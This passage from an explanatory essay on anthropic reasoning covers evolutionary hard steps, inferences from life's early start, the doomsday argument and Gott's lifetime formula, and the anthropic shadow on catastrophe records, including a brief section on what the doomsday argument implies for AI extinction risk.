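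The five steps are more evenly spaced than the model would usually produce, even though their spacing looks like a success for it. Under the model, the steps should fall like points dropped at random on a line. With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years, the shortest of the six gaps should average about 0.16 billion years and the longest about 2.3 billion. One possible reason for the even spacing is that researchers chose the candidates after seeing the dates and had many to choose from. Carter's own list of six, for example, includes sexual reproduction, which is not among the five.

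Other planets would provide a better test. Carter wrote that finding photosynthesis on many planets around other stars could decisively refute the versions with five or six steps, because he counted photosynthesis as an early hard step. Astronomers have not yet found life on any planet around another star.

### An explanation without hard steps

Carter ruled out quick evolution because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists know of one: for most of Earth's history, the air contained too little oxygen for humans. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's level, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years. Animals and cells with nuclei also need some oxygen, so they probably could not have evolved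 before it began to build up, more than 2 billion years ago. Each of these evolutionary steps may have been fairly easy once the environment allowed it.

On this view, we appeared in the first third of the period suitable for humans, if that period began 400 million years ago and will last another 1.0 to 1.9 billion years.

Mills and colleagues also question the usual reason for thinking the steps were improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. Evidence of other occurrences may have disappeared. The ancestors of plants acquired photosynthesis by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years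 ago, we would probably not know about them. The first organisms to make a transition may also have prevented others from following, by taking all the available space or changing the environment. For instance, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life began.

No defender of hard steps seems to have replied directly, although *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) discusses both views. But Carter had already answered an earlier version of the oxygen objection in 2007. Living things produced the oxygen, so he treated its rise as a hard step or the result of one. If he is right, the lack of oxygen is just how a hard step delayed our evolution.

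Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis existed, a breathable atmosphere may have been only a matter of time. This is plausible, but it partly replaces one coincidence with another, because it doesn't explain why oxygen took a few billion years to build up rather than 100 million or 100 billion. If it typically takes 100 billion years, Earth was very lucky and Carter's conclusion stands. Mills and colleagues accept that such "geologic" hard steps are possible and do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They have shown that Carter ruled out quick evolution too easily, which leaves hard steps as one reasonable explanation among several.

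### Life's early start

The oldest fossils are about 3.7 billion years old, and Earth probably had oceans by 4.4 billion years ago. Life therefore began within about 700 million years after oceans formed, and many scientists have inferred from this that life begins easily wherever conditions are right.

The physicists Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, explain why life's early start here doesn't show that life begins easily. Suppose it always takes at least 3.5 billion years to get from the first cells to creatures who wonder about their origins. Then any such creatures on a planet as old as Earth must find that life began there in the first billion years, even if life never began on almost all such planets.

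If life begins easily, a start as early as ours is nearly certain. If it is very rare, the start could have come at any point in the period that would still have left time for us to evolve. This gives a simple formula:

likelihood ratio for easy life ≈ period in which life *had* to begin ÷ period in which it *did* begin

In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, life had to begin within 3 billion years of Earth becoming habitable and did so within 0.2 billion, a ratio of 15. In their conservative cases, the figures are 0.9 and 0.8 billion years, a ratio of only 1.1.

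With evidence this weak, the answer depends mostly on the prior. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis concluded, with 95 per cent confidence, that life has at least a 13 per cent chance of arising on a planet like Earth. Spiegel and Turner found that this result came almost entirely from treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which makes very small values improbable from the start. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (Brewer, 2008) had already argued that life could have started early here even if it arose only once in the universe. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) likewise finds that the prior matters more than the fact that life arose here.

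Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, is more optimistic. (Abiogenesis is the origin of life from non-living matter.) He does not fix the time that intelligence needs to evolve. He treats it as unknown and takes the case least favourable to easy life. If *t* is the time by which life had begun, the odds in favour of easy life are then at least

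*T*/(2*t*)

The 2 appears because life and intelligence are both hard steps in the unfavourable case, and the first of two hard steps is about twice as likely to happen very early as a single hard step. With *T* at 5.3 billion years, the odds are 3.8 to 1 based on the oldest fossils and 8.7 to 1 based on possible chemical traces of life from 4.1 billion years ago. A 2024 genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the conventional threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence. With that date, the odds are at least 10 to 1 for any value of *T*, even if an unknown civilisation arose 535 million years ago.

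Kipping's result doesn't contradict Spiegel and Turner's, since their optimistic case also gave a ratio above 10. The main difference is the earlier date, which he admits may be wrong. His odds also have to be multiplied by the prior odds, so someone who began by thinking the odds against easy life were 1,000 to 1 should still put them at about 77 to 1.

The odds also depend on how many hard steps followed the origin of life, and life's early start is less impressive if there were many. Kipping treats the whole path from the first cells to intelligence as a single step. If Carter is right that there were about five hard steps, and life was the first, it would naturally come early and the odds would fall to about 5 to 1.

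*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects the correction altogether. It argues that we should assess the evidence from the standpoint of a time before life began, when Earth was one lifeless planet among many, and it puts the probability that life begins quickly above 0.91. But imagining an earlier date does not make Earth a random choice, because we picked it out only because we live here.

### Combining existence with selection

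A recent proposal tries to put these calculations on a common basis. In Neal's method, full non-indexical conditioning, you take account of the fact that someone with your memories exists. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, add a second fact, that you are the one selected from among all observers. They call the result full indexical conditioning. For an observer called Alice, the probability of the evidence is

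P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists)

Suppose there are *M* observers, each with a tiny chance ε of having exactly Alice's memories. The first factor is about ε*M* and the second is 1/*M*, so *M* cancels, and Alice's existence gives her no reason to favour a crowded universe.

This makes a big difference to estimates of how common life is. Brewer and colleagues start with a prior over the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, treating every power of ten as equally likely. If Alice considers only the first factor, she becomes 99.9 per cent sure that this chance is above one in a thousand, without looking at any planets. If she also includes the second factor, she learns only that the chance is probably large enough for there to be observers somewhere.

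The second factor brings back the problem of the reference class, but Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class makes no difference if the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice knows she was born in Wales but knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. If her reference class is everyone in those two countries, the probability of her evidence is proportional to the Welsh share of their combined population. If she first treats every share as equally likely, her probability that Wales has more people rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

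Now she enlarges the class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The Welsh share of this larger group is

(share living in Wales or the United States) × (Welsh share of *those* people)

The second term is unchanged, so she reaches the same conclusion about Wales and the United States. If the class is too small, for example if it contains only Alice, the selection factor disappears and she is using Neal's method again.

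This works if the two terms are independent in Alice's prior, but not in general. In Carlsmith's coin case with chimpanzees, full indexical conditioning gives the same answers as SSA, so the probability of heads still depends on whether chimpanzees are in the reference class. An appendix to the paper shows that an extra term can remain when the proportions are linked. Brewer and colleagues leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

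Their method is still useful for comparing earlier analyses of life's early start. It splits the evidence into the existence of any observers, our presence at this point in Earth's history, and the date when life began. Brewer's 2008 formula uses only the last, and a simplified version of Kipping's uses the last two. The formulas differ only in what they treat as already known, though they looked like rivals.

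All three versions favour easy life only weakly. If life began after 0.5 billion years in a window of 10 billion, the best-fitting rate explains the evidence about seven times better than a very low rate does. With Brewer's 2008 formula, the advantage is about threefold. Even these figures may be too high, because Brewer and colleagues assume that a planet produces the same number of observers however late life begins, which leaves out the effect that Spiegel and Turner pointed out.

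Brewer and colleagues also consider why we orbit a G-type star, the Sun's class, when small red stars called M dwarfs are more common and will be even more so in the future. As with Wales, the evidence counts against theories in which M dwarfs host the great majority of observers, but the two kinds of star could still host similar numbers. Because the evidence concerns individuals, it may only mean that civilisations around G-type stars have larger populations. We also can't infer from it when life appears around M dwarfs, unless we assume that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star. Without that assumption, most life around M dwarfs could appear in the distant future.

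### Finding a second example

Anthropic reasoning has probably been most useful in correcting the inference from life's early start. Many scientists had made this mistake, and we can correct it using dates and lifetimes that geologists and astronomers can check. The size of the correction is uncertain because nobody knows how long intelligence usually takes to evolve, but its direction is clear.

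The correction does not establish how common life is, and the choice between SSA and SIA again affects the estimate. Both rules account for the bias in *when* life began, but our existence is strong evidence that many planets have life only under SIA, not under SSA or full indexical conditioning.

We had to find ourselves on a planet with life, whether or not life also began elsewhere, so finding a second origin of life nearby would be evidence free of this bias. Spiegel and Turner calculate that discovering one, on Mars for example, would make it far less probable that life is extremely rare. Microbes on Mars that were related to us would not count, because meteorites could have carried life from one planet to the other.

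## Does the doomsday argument work, and have forecasts like it come true?

The doomsday argument uses our place in the order of human births to infer that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, but the philosopher John Leslie was the first to publish it, in 1989. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version, with a formula for predicting how long almost anything will last. The arithmetic of the Carter-Leslie argument is correct, but the argument relies on SSA and on a reference class that nobody has to accept. Gott's formula has had many successes, but they are almost no evidence about the future of humanity.

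### A shift of a thousand to one

Suppose one urn holds ten numbered balls and another holds a million. You pick an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random and get number 7. The chance of drawing that number was one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that you picked the small urn.

Leslie treats people like the balls, numbered in order of birth. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom works through an example with two hypotheses. Either 200 billion humans will ever live, or 200 trillion will. Suppose that ordinary evidence about nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers gives the smaller total a probability of 5 per cent. About 60 billion people have been born so far, so that is roughly your birth rank. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the chance of having exactly your rank is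 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000, and the odds become

(5 : 95) × (1,000 : 1) = 5,000 : 95

This is about 53 to 1, so the probability of the smaller total rises from 5 to 98 per cent.

Brewer and colleagues put our birth rank at about 50 billion, and Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, puts it at about 100 billion, but the difference doesn't matter because any rank that is possible under both totals gives the same ratio. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) explains that when a hypothesis allows many outcomes, each has a small probability, so Bayes' theorem penalises the hypothesis whichever outcome occurs. The shift therefore does not depend on our being in the middle of history. Judged by birth rank alone, the best-supported total is the one equal to your own rank, which would make you the last human.

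Leslie stressed that the argument only changes probabilities, so the prior still matters. Someone who began by giving the smaller total one chance in a million should end up giving it about 0.1 per cent. The argument also does not justify fatalism. If better safety measures reduced the prior from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the final probability would fall from 98 to 83 per cent.

### Nobody drew us from an urn

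The calculation treats your birth rank as a random draw, which needs justifying. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which defends the argument, says that we have no particular reason to think we were born especially early or late. It compares this to expecting to die within a normal human lifespan because we take ourselves to be ordinary people. The comparison is weak because we know about human lifespans from watching other people die, whereas we have never seen another humanity end.

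Bostrom looked for a better justification and did not find one. When you draw a numbered ball, it is clear what you should believe before you look at the number. To defend the doomsday argument in the same way, we would need a situation in which you knew everything relevant about the risks to humanity but had no idea of your birth rank. Bostrom imagined that humanity is one of a million similar species. You would then not know your rank among all observers, but you would still know that you were about the 60 billionth member of your own species. He concluded that people who don't find the argument's probabilities intuitive can reasonably decline to adopt them.

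The result also depends on whether there are aliens. Suppose there are very many civilisations, half of which end after 200 billion births and half after 200 trillion. Nearly all observers belong to the long-lived ones, so before you consider your birth rank, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that you do too. Your low rank then brings the odds back to even. Bostrom notes in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* that the two shifts cancel exactly if the reference class includes all intelligent beings. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, finds it very strange that our chances of survival should depend on civilisations that can never affect us.

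### The cure and its price

Under SIA, the larger total starts with an advantage, because it gives you a thousand times as many chances to exist. The calculation becomes

(5 : 95) × (1 : 1,000) × (1,000 : 1) = 5 : 95

The probability of the smaller total is back at 5 per cent. The two updates cancel for any total *N*, because you multiply the prior by *N* for your existence and by 1/*N* for your rank. Neal gets the same answer without SIA. On his method, you learn from your birth rank only that at least 60 billion people will have lived, which is true on both hypotheses.

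Olum defends SIA with a thought experiment. An experimenter with a large pool of volunteers tosses a coin, then puts ten of them in numbered rooms on heads or a thousand on tails. If she picks people at random, being picked is evidence for tails, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms cancels that evidence. If she promised in advance to include *you*, being picked isn't evidence either way, and a low room number is strong evidence for heads. Olum argues that our situation is like the random version, because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way. The experimenter can promise places to at most ten people, so at least 990 of the thousand people on tails received no promise. Someone who uses the doomsday argument in effect assumes that they were bound to exist, however many people there turned out to be.

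This is a good argument, but SIA also supports the Presumptuous Philosopher, who is sure that the universe is enormous before anyone has done the experiment. Olum mostly accepts this. He also suggests that a theory might be improbable in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the extra weight SIA gives to larger universes. But if we applied the same penalty to large human populations, the doomsday shift would return, so he would have to explain why the penalty applies only in cosmology.

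Leslie raised an objection with a more realistic example. According to one theory, planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose someone had proposed this before anyone knew where the Sun was, and astronomers then found the Sun at that distance. Most people would call this a success for the theory. Under SIA, however, the theory starts out less probable than the theory that planets are everywhere, because it implies fewer observers, and the discovery only makes the two equally probable. Olum admits that this is "quite counterintuitive" but accepts it.

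*Apocalypse Now?* also objects that everyone who uses SIA in this way will believe they live unusually early in history. But this is true only of people whose other evidence already pointed to a long future, and people near the end of history might have quite different evidence. SIA doesn't guarantee optimism either, since some philosophers use it to argue that whatever stops civilisations from spreading through space is probably still ahead of us.

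### Which population?

Anyone who accepts the doomsday shift has to say who counts as human. Leslie thought we could choose more or less as we liked. If an urn contains balls in various shades, you can ask how many are red, or how many are anywhere from pink to purple, and the calculation works either way. Similarly, we can ask how many two-armed humans there will be, or include descendants with three arms and "godlike intelligence".

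Some choices of reference class give silly answers. For example, people have heard of the doomsday argument only since the 1980s, so anyone who uses the class of such people will expect it to disappear much sooner than humanity would on the usual calculation. Its disappearance might just mean that philosophers had lost interest in the argument.

Brewer and colleagues, who think the choice is harmless, apply full indexical conditioning to their observer Alice. Her memories include her birth rank, and only one person can have that rank. The chance that she exists is therefore the same for every total population *N* large enough to include her, while the chance that she is selected is 1/*N*, so the Carter-Leslie shift still follows. Leaving Alice's rank out of her description would bring in SIA's factor of *N*, but learning her rank would then add another factor of 1/*N*, which cancels it.

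They then let Alice consider the whole genus *Homo*, which includes Neanderthals. Her chance of being selected is

(share of *Homo* that is *Homo sapiens*) × 1/(total *Homo sapiens*) = 1/(total *Homo*)

Alice can therefore make two doomsday calculations, one for each population. Her birth rank is higher in the larger group, so the calculation for that group predicts more births. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because they are about different populations. But this only helps someone who already knows which populations a human can fairly represent.

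Brewer and colleagues also accept the odd consequence that, if Alice learned she was the last human alive, the same reasoning would count against a large *past* population. They reply that she would have plenty of other evidence about the past, and that the 1/*N* factor is modest. The first point is reasonable, but a factor of 1,000 is not modest when the question is whether humanity has a vast future.

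### Gott's formula

Gott's version needs only the age of the thing in question. If you see it at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are in the middle 95 per cent of that life. At the start of this stretch, 1/40 of the life has passed and 39/40 remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of the stretch, the proportions are reversed. With 95 per cent confidence, then,

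past/39 < future < 39 × past

More generally, the chance that the future is at least *Y* times as long as the past is 1/(1 + *Y*). *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so by this formula our species should last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) points out that this is close to the prediction from other mammal species, which last about 2 million years on average.

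Gott's forecast changes a lot if we measure history in births, which is appropriate if you are a random *person*. Assuming 70 billion births so far, Olum gives Gott's range as 1.8 billion to 2.7 trillion more, which would take from about 13 years to about 19,000 years at current birth rates. Measuring history in years instead gives a minimum of 5,100 years.

### The tests

Gott had the idea in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. By his own account in *A grim reckoning* (Gott 1997), he told a friend that there was a 50 per cent chance the wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. This is a weak test of the method because it is a single case and Gott published the method only after the wall had come down.

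Gott did better with the 44 plays and musicals that were running in New York on 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his formula's 95 per cent limits. Its predictions for the 313 heads of state and government in power that day were right in 295 cases and wrong in 17, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.6 per cent among the decided cases. Other people used the formula to predict that Britain's Conservatives, after 14 years in government, would stay in office for between 4.3 months and 546 more years. They lost power after 3.6 years.

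The record for companies is less complete. Gott included Microsoft and General Motors in a list of 14 forecasts that the *Wall Street Journal* published in January 2000. By 2007 both had outlasted their lower limits, but their upper limits are centuries away.

These are real predictions, and the result for world leaders is almost exactly what Gott said it would be. But the upper limit is always 1,521 times the lower one, so the formula is rarely informative about a particular case. For Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days, it gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. Gott also used the constitutional rules and the careers of earlier presidents to calculate a range of 226 to 2,796 days. Clinton left after 2,795 more days, so both ranges were correct, but the second was far more useful.

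A correct forecast can also be weaker evidence than it looks. In 1996 Gott predicted that the Chicago White Sox, who had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, would win one between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves (2008) calculates in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's formula gave them a 10 per cent chance of winning by then. If every team had an equal chance each year, the figure would have been 26 per cent, so the result favoured that assumption over Gott's formula by 2.6 to 1.

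### Dogs, and what they show

Caves mainly objects that the formula is almost trivially true of a mixed collection but often false of any particular member of it. In a large group of dogs of all ages, about half will be in the first half of their lives. It doesn't follow that a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs owned by people in his department and picked the six older than ten. For each one he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Physics World reported that Gott thought the bet was biased against his theory and said, "I don't do bets." All six dogs had died by 2008.

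Gott replies that the oldest dogs are special by definition, and that his 95 per cent range would do well on all 24. That is correct, but he thereby concedes the most important point, that the formula can fail for particular dogs whose ages are known. Humanity is also one particular thing whose age he knows.

Once you know a thing's age, how much longer you should expect it to last depends on how long such things usually last. Caves shows that Gott's formula is then right only if the prior probability of a total lifetime *T* is proportional to 1/*T*². Under that prior, the chance of lasting at least twice as long is always one half, whatever the age. Olum checked the Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990 and found that for longer runs the distribution was close to this, with an exponent of about 1.7 instead of 2. So Gott's success there is partly due to how the lengths of Broadway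 runs are distributed. The formula did worse for new shows. It gives a show four days old a 97.5 per cent chance of closing within 156 more days, but in Olum's data the chance was only 78 per cent.

Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) attacks the formula's logic with an example of two plays, one that has been running for 100 weeks and another for 10. The formula gives the newer play an even chance of running for another 10 weeks. But both plays have been running at the same time for 10 weeks, so the formula also gives an even chance that both will run for another 10. Both can be true only if the older play is certain to last another 10 weeks if the newer one does, which is absurd.

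Gott's best defence is that we have statistics on dogs and presidents but none on intelligent species, so a prior that assumes no particular timescale is the best we can do. Caves agrees that Gott's formula is the best bet when we can't identify a relevant timescale. For humanity, though, we do have relevant information. Olum points out that our age has little to do with many of the present dangers, which come from having the technology to destroy ourselves without good safeguards. A formula that uses only our age also can't reflect his view that we may well destroy ourselves fairly soon, but could last an extremely long time if we survive long enough to settle the galaxy.

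A deeper reason the tests do not carry over is that Gott could have visited Berlin before the wall went up or after it came down, whereas no human could have visited human history from outside it. A wall that stands for a century is more likely to be there when a tourist arrives than one that stands for a decade. This cancels the inference from the wall's young age, just as SIA cancels the doomsday shift. Nobody disputes the cancellation for walls, because tourists exist whether or not the wall does. Defenders of SSA and SIA disagree about whether a similar factor applies to us, and more successful forecasts about plays or governments could not settle that disagreement.

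### What follows for AI risk

If you accept the Carter-Leslie shift despite all this, its effect on your estimate of AI risk depends mainly on how many people you think will ever live if we avoid disaster. Suppose you give a 10 per cent chance to AI wiping out humanity in about 20 years. At current birth rates, roughly 63 billion people would have lived by then. If the alternative is a total of 200 trillion people, the probability of this disaster rises to 99.7 per cent. If the alternative is 200 billion, which would take about another 1,000 years at current birth rates, it rises only to 26 per cent. Under SIA, it stays at 10 per cent in both cases.

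The argument also raises the probability of a pandemic that kills everyone in 20 years by the same factor as that of an equally deadly AI disaster at that time, so it gives no reason to work on one instead of the other.

The total number of humans could be small without anything terrible happening. If people lived much longer and had far fewer children, another 140 billion births could take a very long time. Or humans might be replaced by successors who fall outside the reference class. Leslie thought this would not matter for the next few centuries, because machines were unlikely to think soon in ways that encouraged people to call them human. Bostrom replied that many people who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of this century.

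The choice of reference class matters more if there may be digital minds. Suppose 200 billion humans ever live, and afterwards there is either nobody or 200 trillion digital minds. A human's birth rank favours the empty future by about 1,000 to 1 if digital minds count, but favours neither future if only humans do. Gott counts them, and asks anyone who expects technology to give us a billion-year future, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?" Brewer and colleagues similarly regard the fact that you are a conscious human as weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings.

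On this wider count, the argument makes it improbable that a flourishing civilisation of digital people will arise or that conscious AI systems will take over and then multiply. It can't be used to judge whether the successors would be good or bad. If AI systems are not observers at all, it also can't distinguish a world they run after our extinction from an empty one.

The doomsday argument's result also depends on whether you count people or moments of experience. A billion digital minds that each lasted a million years would add less than 2 per cent to the number of births so far, so the argument would hardly count against that future if you regard yourself as a random person. But those minds would have hundreds of times as many years of experience as all the humans who have ever lived, so the same future becomes very improbable if you regard yourself as a random moment of experience.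 It is also unclear whether a thousand identical programs are a thousand observers or one. There is no agreed way to decide these questions, and the answers can change the probability of doom by a factor of hundreds.

### When anyone could check

Nobody has yet tested the main forecast. The hypothesis that only 200 billion people will ever live could be proven false in about 1,000 years at current birth rates. Gott's upper limit of 2.7 trillion births is about 19,000 years away, and his upper limit on how long humanity will last is 7.8 million years away. If digital minds count as births, creating enough of them could push the total past 2.7 trillion much sooner.

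If humanity outlasts Gott's forecast, people will be able to see that it failed, but if humanity ends within the forecast range, there may be nobody left to record the success. Even a failure would not refute the method, since Gott expects one forecast in forty to fall short of the true duration. He could check his success rate on world leaders because he had 313 of them. A similar check for humanity would require knowing the fates of many civilisations, and we know of only our own.

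## Does our survival so far hide the size of catastrophic risks?

The doomsday argument draws conclusions about the future from our place in history. A related argument is that our survival may bias the record of past catastrophes. Geologists estimate the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes partly by counting past impacts and eruptions, but nobody can count a catastrophe that wiped out their own ancestors. If the worst cases are missing, the danger may be greater than the record suggests. The effect on estimates of natural risk is probably small. The bias hardly applies to nuclear war or AI, where the main problem is the short record.

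### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave that name to the range of past catastrophes we could not have observed because they would have prevented our existence. In their example, an eruption as large as Toba's, in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, has a 50 per cent chance of happening in any million years, and humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 100 planets like ours, 50 would have no eruption in a million years, and only 5 of the other 50 would still have people. Of the 55 inhabited planets, 5 would therefore have had an eruption, or 9 per cent. The true chance, 50 per cent, is 5.5 times as high.

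If *P* is the true chance of an eruption and *Q* the chance of surviving one, the true chance exceeds the observed frequency by a factor of

(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that if an event is certain to kill everyone, we can't use the historical record to estimate how probable it is.

They limited the claim to hazards that we understand poorly and estimate mainly from traces on Earth. It doesn't cover collisions with black holes, for instance, because astronomers can estimate that risk by studying the Sun's neighbourhood. As a possible illustration of the shadow, they plotted the known impact craters by size and age and found no very large recent ones. But very large impacts are rare, so we should expect few or none in any short period even without a selection effect.

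### Survival is evidence too

Suppose the risk of extinction per century is either 1/2 or 1/10, we initially consider the two equally likely, and we have survived three centuries. The chance of surviving that long is (1/2)³ = 0.125 at the higher risk and (9/10)³ = 0.729 at the lower. The likelihood ratio is 5.8, so the probability of the lower risk rises from 50 to 85 per cent. Someone who fully accepts the anthropic shadow must reject this update, on the grounds that we could only have observed our own survival.

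Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter whether we could have had different evidence. He argues for this in four steps:

1. Jacob tosses a biased coin many times. He should conclude that the chance of heads is close to the proportion of heads he gets.
2. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it never does. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the silence tells him nothing more about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were.
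3. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies volcanoes on Earth. An eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark, so she should conclude that the chance of an eruption is close to the frequency in Earth's record.
4. Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows. They differ only in that he is Jack and she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should agree with her.

The factor of 5.5 is correct, but it describes what survivors will see if the true chance is 1/2. We know what we see and want to find the true chance. Suppose our record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and compare a true chance of 1/2 with one of 1/11. Among survivors, this record is 3.9 times more probable if the true chance is 1/2, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survival through all 11 periods is 281 times more probable if the true chance is 1/11. Together,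 these favour the lower chance by 72 to 1, the same ratio we would get by counting eruptions and ignoring that they can be fatal. Thomas calls leaving out the factor of 281 a form of base-rate neglect.

He also explains why the comparison with a fishing net can mislead. In the usual story, the size of the net's holes is no evidence about the fish in the pond. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught any. Similarly, our survival limits what we can observe, but it is also evidence about the danger.

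A practical choice leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a colony lands at random on one of two planets, one with each level of risk, and after three centuries the survivors can stay or move to the other planet. They have an 84 per cent chance of surviving the next century if they stay and a 56 per cent chance if they move. If their survival had taught them nothing about the risk, the two chances would be equal.

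### How a defender could bring the shadow back

Thomas's argument is strong, but someone who accepts SSA and believes that there are many planets like ours can resist it. Suppose all these planets face the same risk, and observers evolve only in the fourth century. With enough planets, some will survive even at the higher risk. Observers will then exist whether the risk is high or low, and all of them will look back on three centuries without a fatal disaster. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so there is no update, and the survivors' records understate the danger just as Ćirković and colleagues say. The same reasoning stops us from treating the fact that life arose on Earth as evidence that life is common. It also fits the geological record, since most of the impacts and eruptions in it happened long before anyone could study them.

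Other assumptions keep the update. Under SIA the ratio is 5.8 however many planets there are, because a lower risk means more observers in our position. Under SSA it is also 5.8 if ours is the only planet, because at the higher risk there would probably be no observers at all. If there are many planets, and people live on them in all four centuries and belong to the reference class, SSA gives 3.2. (Including people born later would bring in the doomsday argument and reduce the ratio further.)

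The defence has the awkward consequence that our estimate of the risk from volcanoes would depend on how many people live safely elsewhere. This is much like Olum's complaint about aliens and the doomsday argument. If each dangerous planet has a safe neighbour like Jill's Mars, with as many people as the dangerous planet has if it survives, then under SSA the ratio in the case where observers evolve late rises from 1 to 3.8. It approaches 5.8 as the number of safe observers grows. A defender of SSA could still object that Thomas changed the problem by introducing Jill.

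Thomas prefers to match his beliefs to known chances in ordinary situations, and not to worry about what someone with no idea who or where they are should think. This seems better than letting beliefs about geology depend on the number of Martians. But this preference is a choice between theories of anthropic reasoning, so he has not completely ruled out the anthropic shadow for disasters that happened before there were observers.

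### Limits on natural extinction

Some researchers have tried to find limits on natural risk that hold even if the anthropic shadow is real. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy or permanently sterilise a planet. Their simplest method was to look at objects whose destruction would not have affected us. The other planets in our solar system have all lasted 4.6 billion years, so events such as planets turning into black holes must be rare.

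This method fails for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy us as soon as we saw it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They used a model of planet formation to calculate that if vacuum decay happened more often than about once every 1.1 billion years, at most 0.1 per cent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth.

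The second method works only for catastrophes that also stop new planets from forming. Kent (2005), in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that asteroids and black holes would not do this. He soon withdrew the comment, and Tegmark and Bostrom's revised paper uses Earth's formation date only for vacuum decay.

Thomas points out that the universe's survival for 13.7 billion years gives a similar limit more directly. At 95 per cent confidence, the typical time between catastrophes is at least 4.5 billion years by his calculation and at least 2.5 billion by Tegmark and Bostrom's. Correcting for the anthropic shadow therefore changes the limit by less than a factor of two.

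For human extinction, the most useful figures come from Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They did not list hazards one by one, which might miss some. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ from all natural causes together, so the chance that a species lasts at least *t* years is

e^(−μ*t*)

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long would be 10 per cent if the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000, and one in a million if it were 1 in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000, or about 0.01 per cent per century.

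They also tested whether selection could distort these limits. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case only species with a long past could study their own extinction risk. If science arises by chance at a constant rate, however low, this effect changes the limits by less than a factor of two, because if extinction were common, the few species that developed science in time would have done so unusually early and would see only a short past.

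The limits fail only if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks that even a fixed delay would make no difference, because surviving it is evidence that extinction is rare.

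Other species provide a useful check because we can observe their extinctions. Human species and their close relatives typically lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record, which fits the limits based on 200,000 years of human survival. If we had survived only by extraordinary luck, we might expect to find evidence of narrow escapes. Ćirković and colleagues suggested that the Toba eruption was one, and that it may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most great apes did not suffer a population collapse at the time.

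### The Cold War

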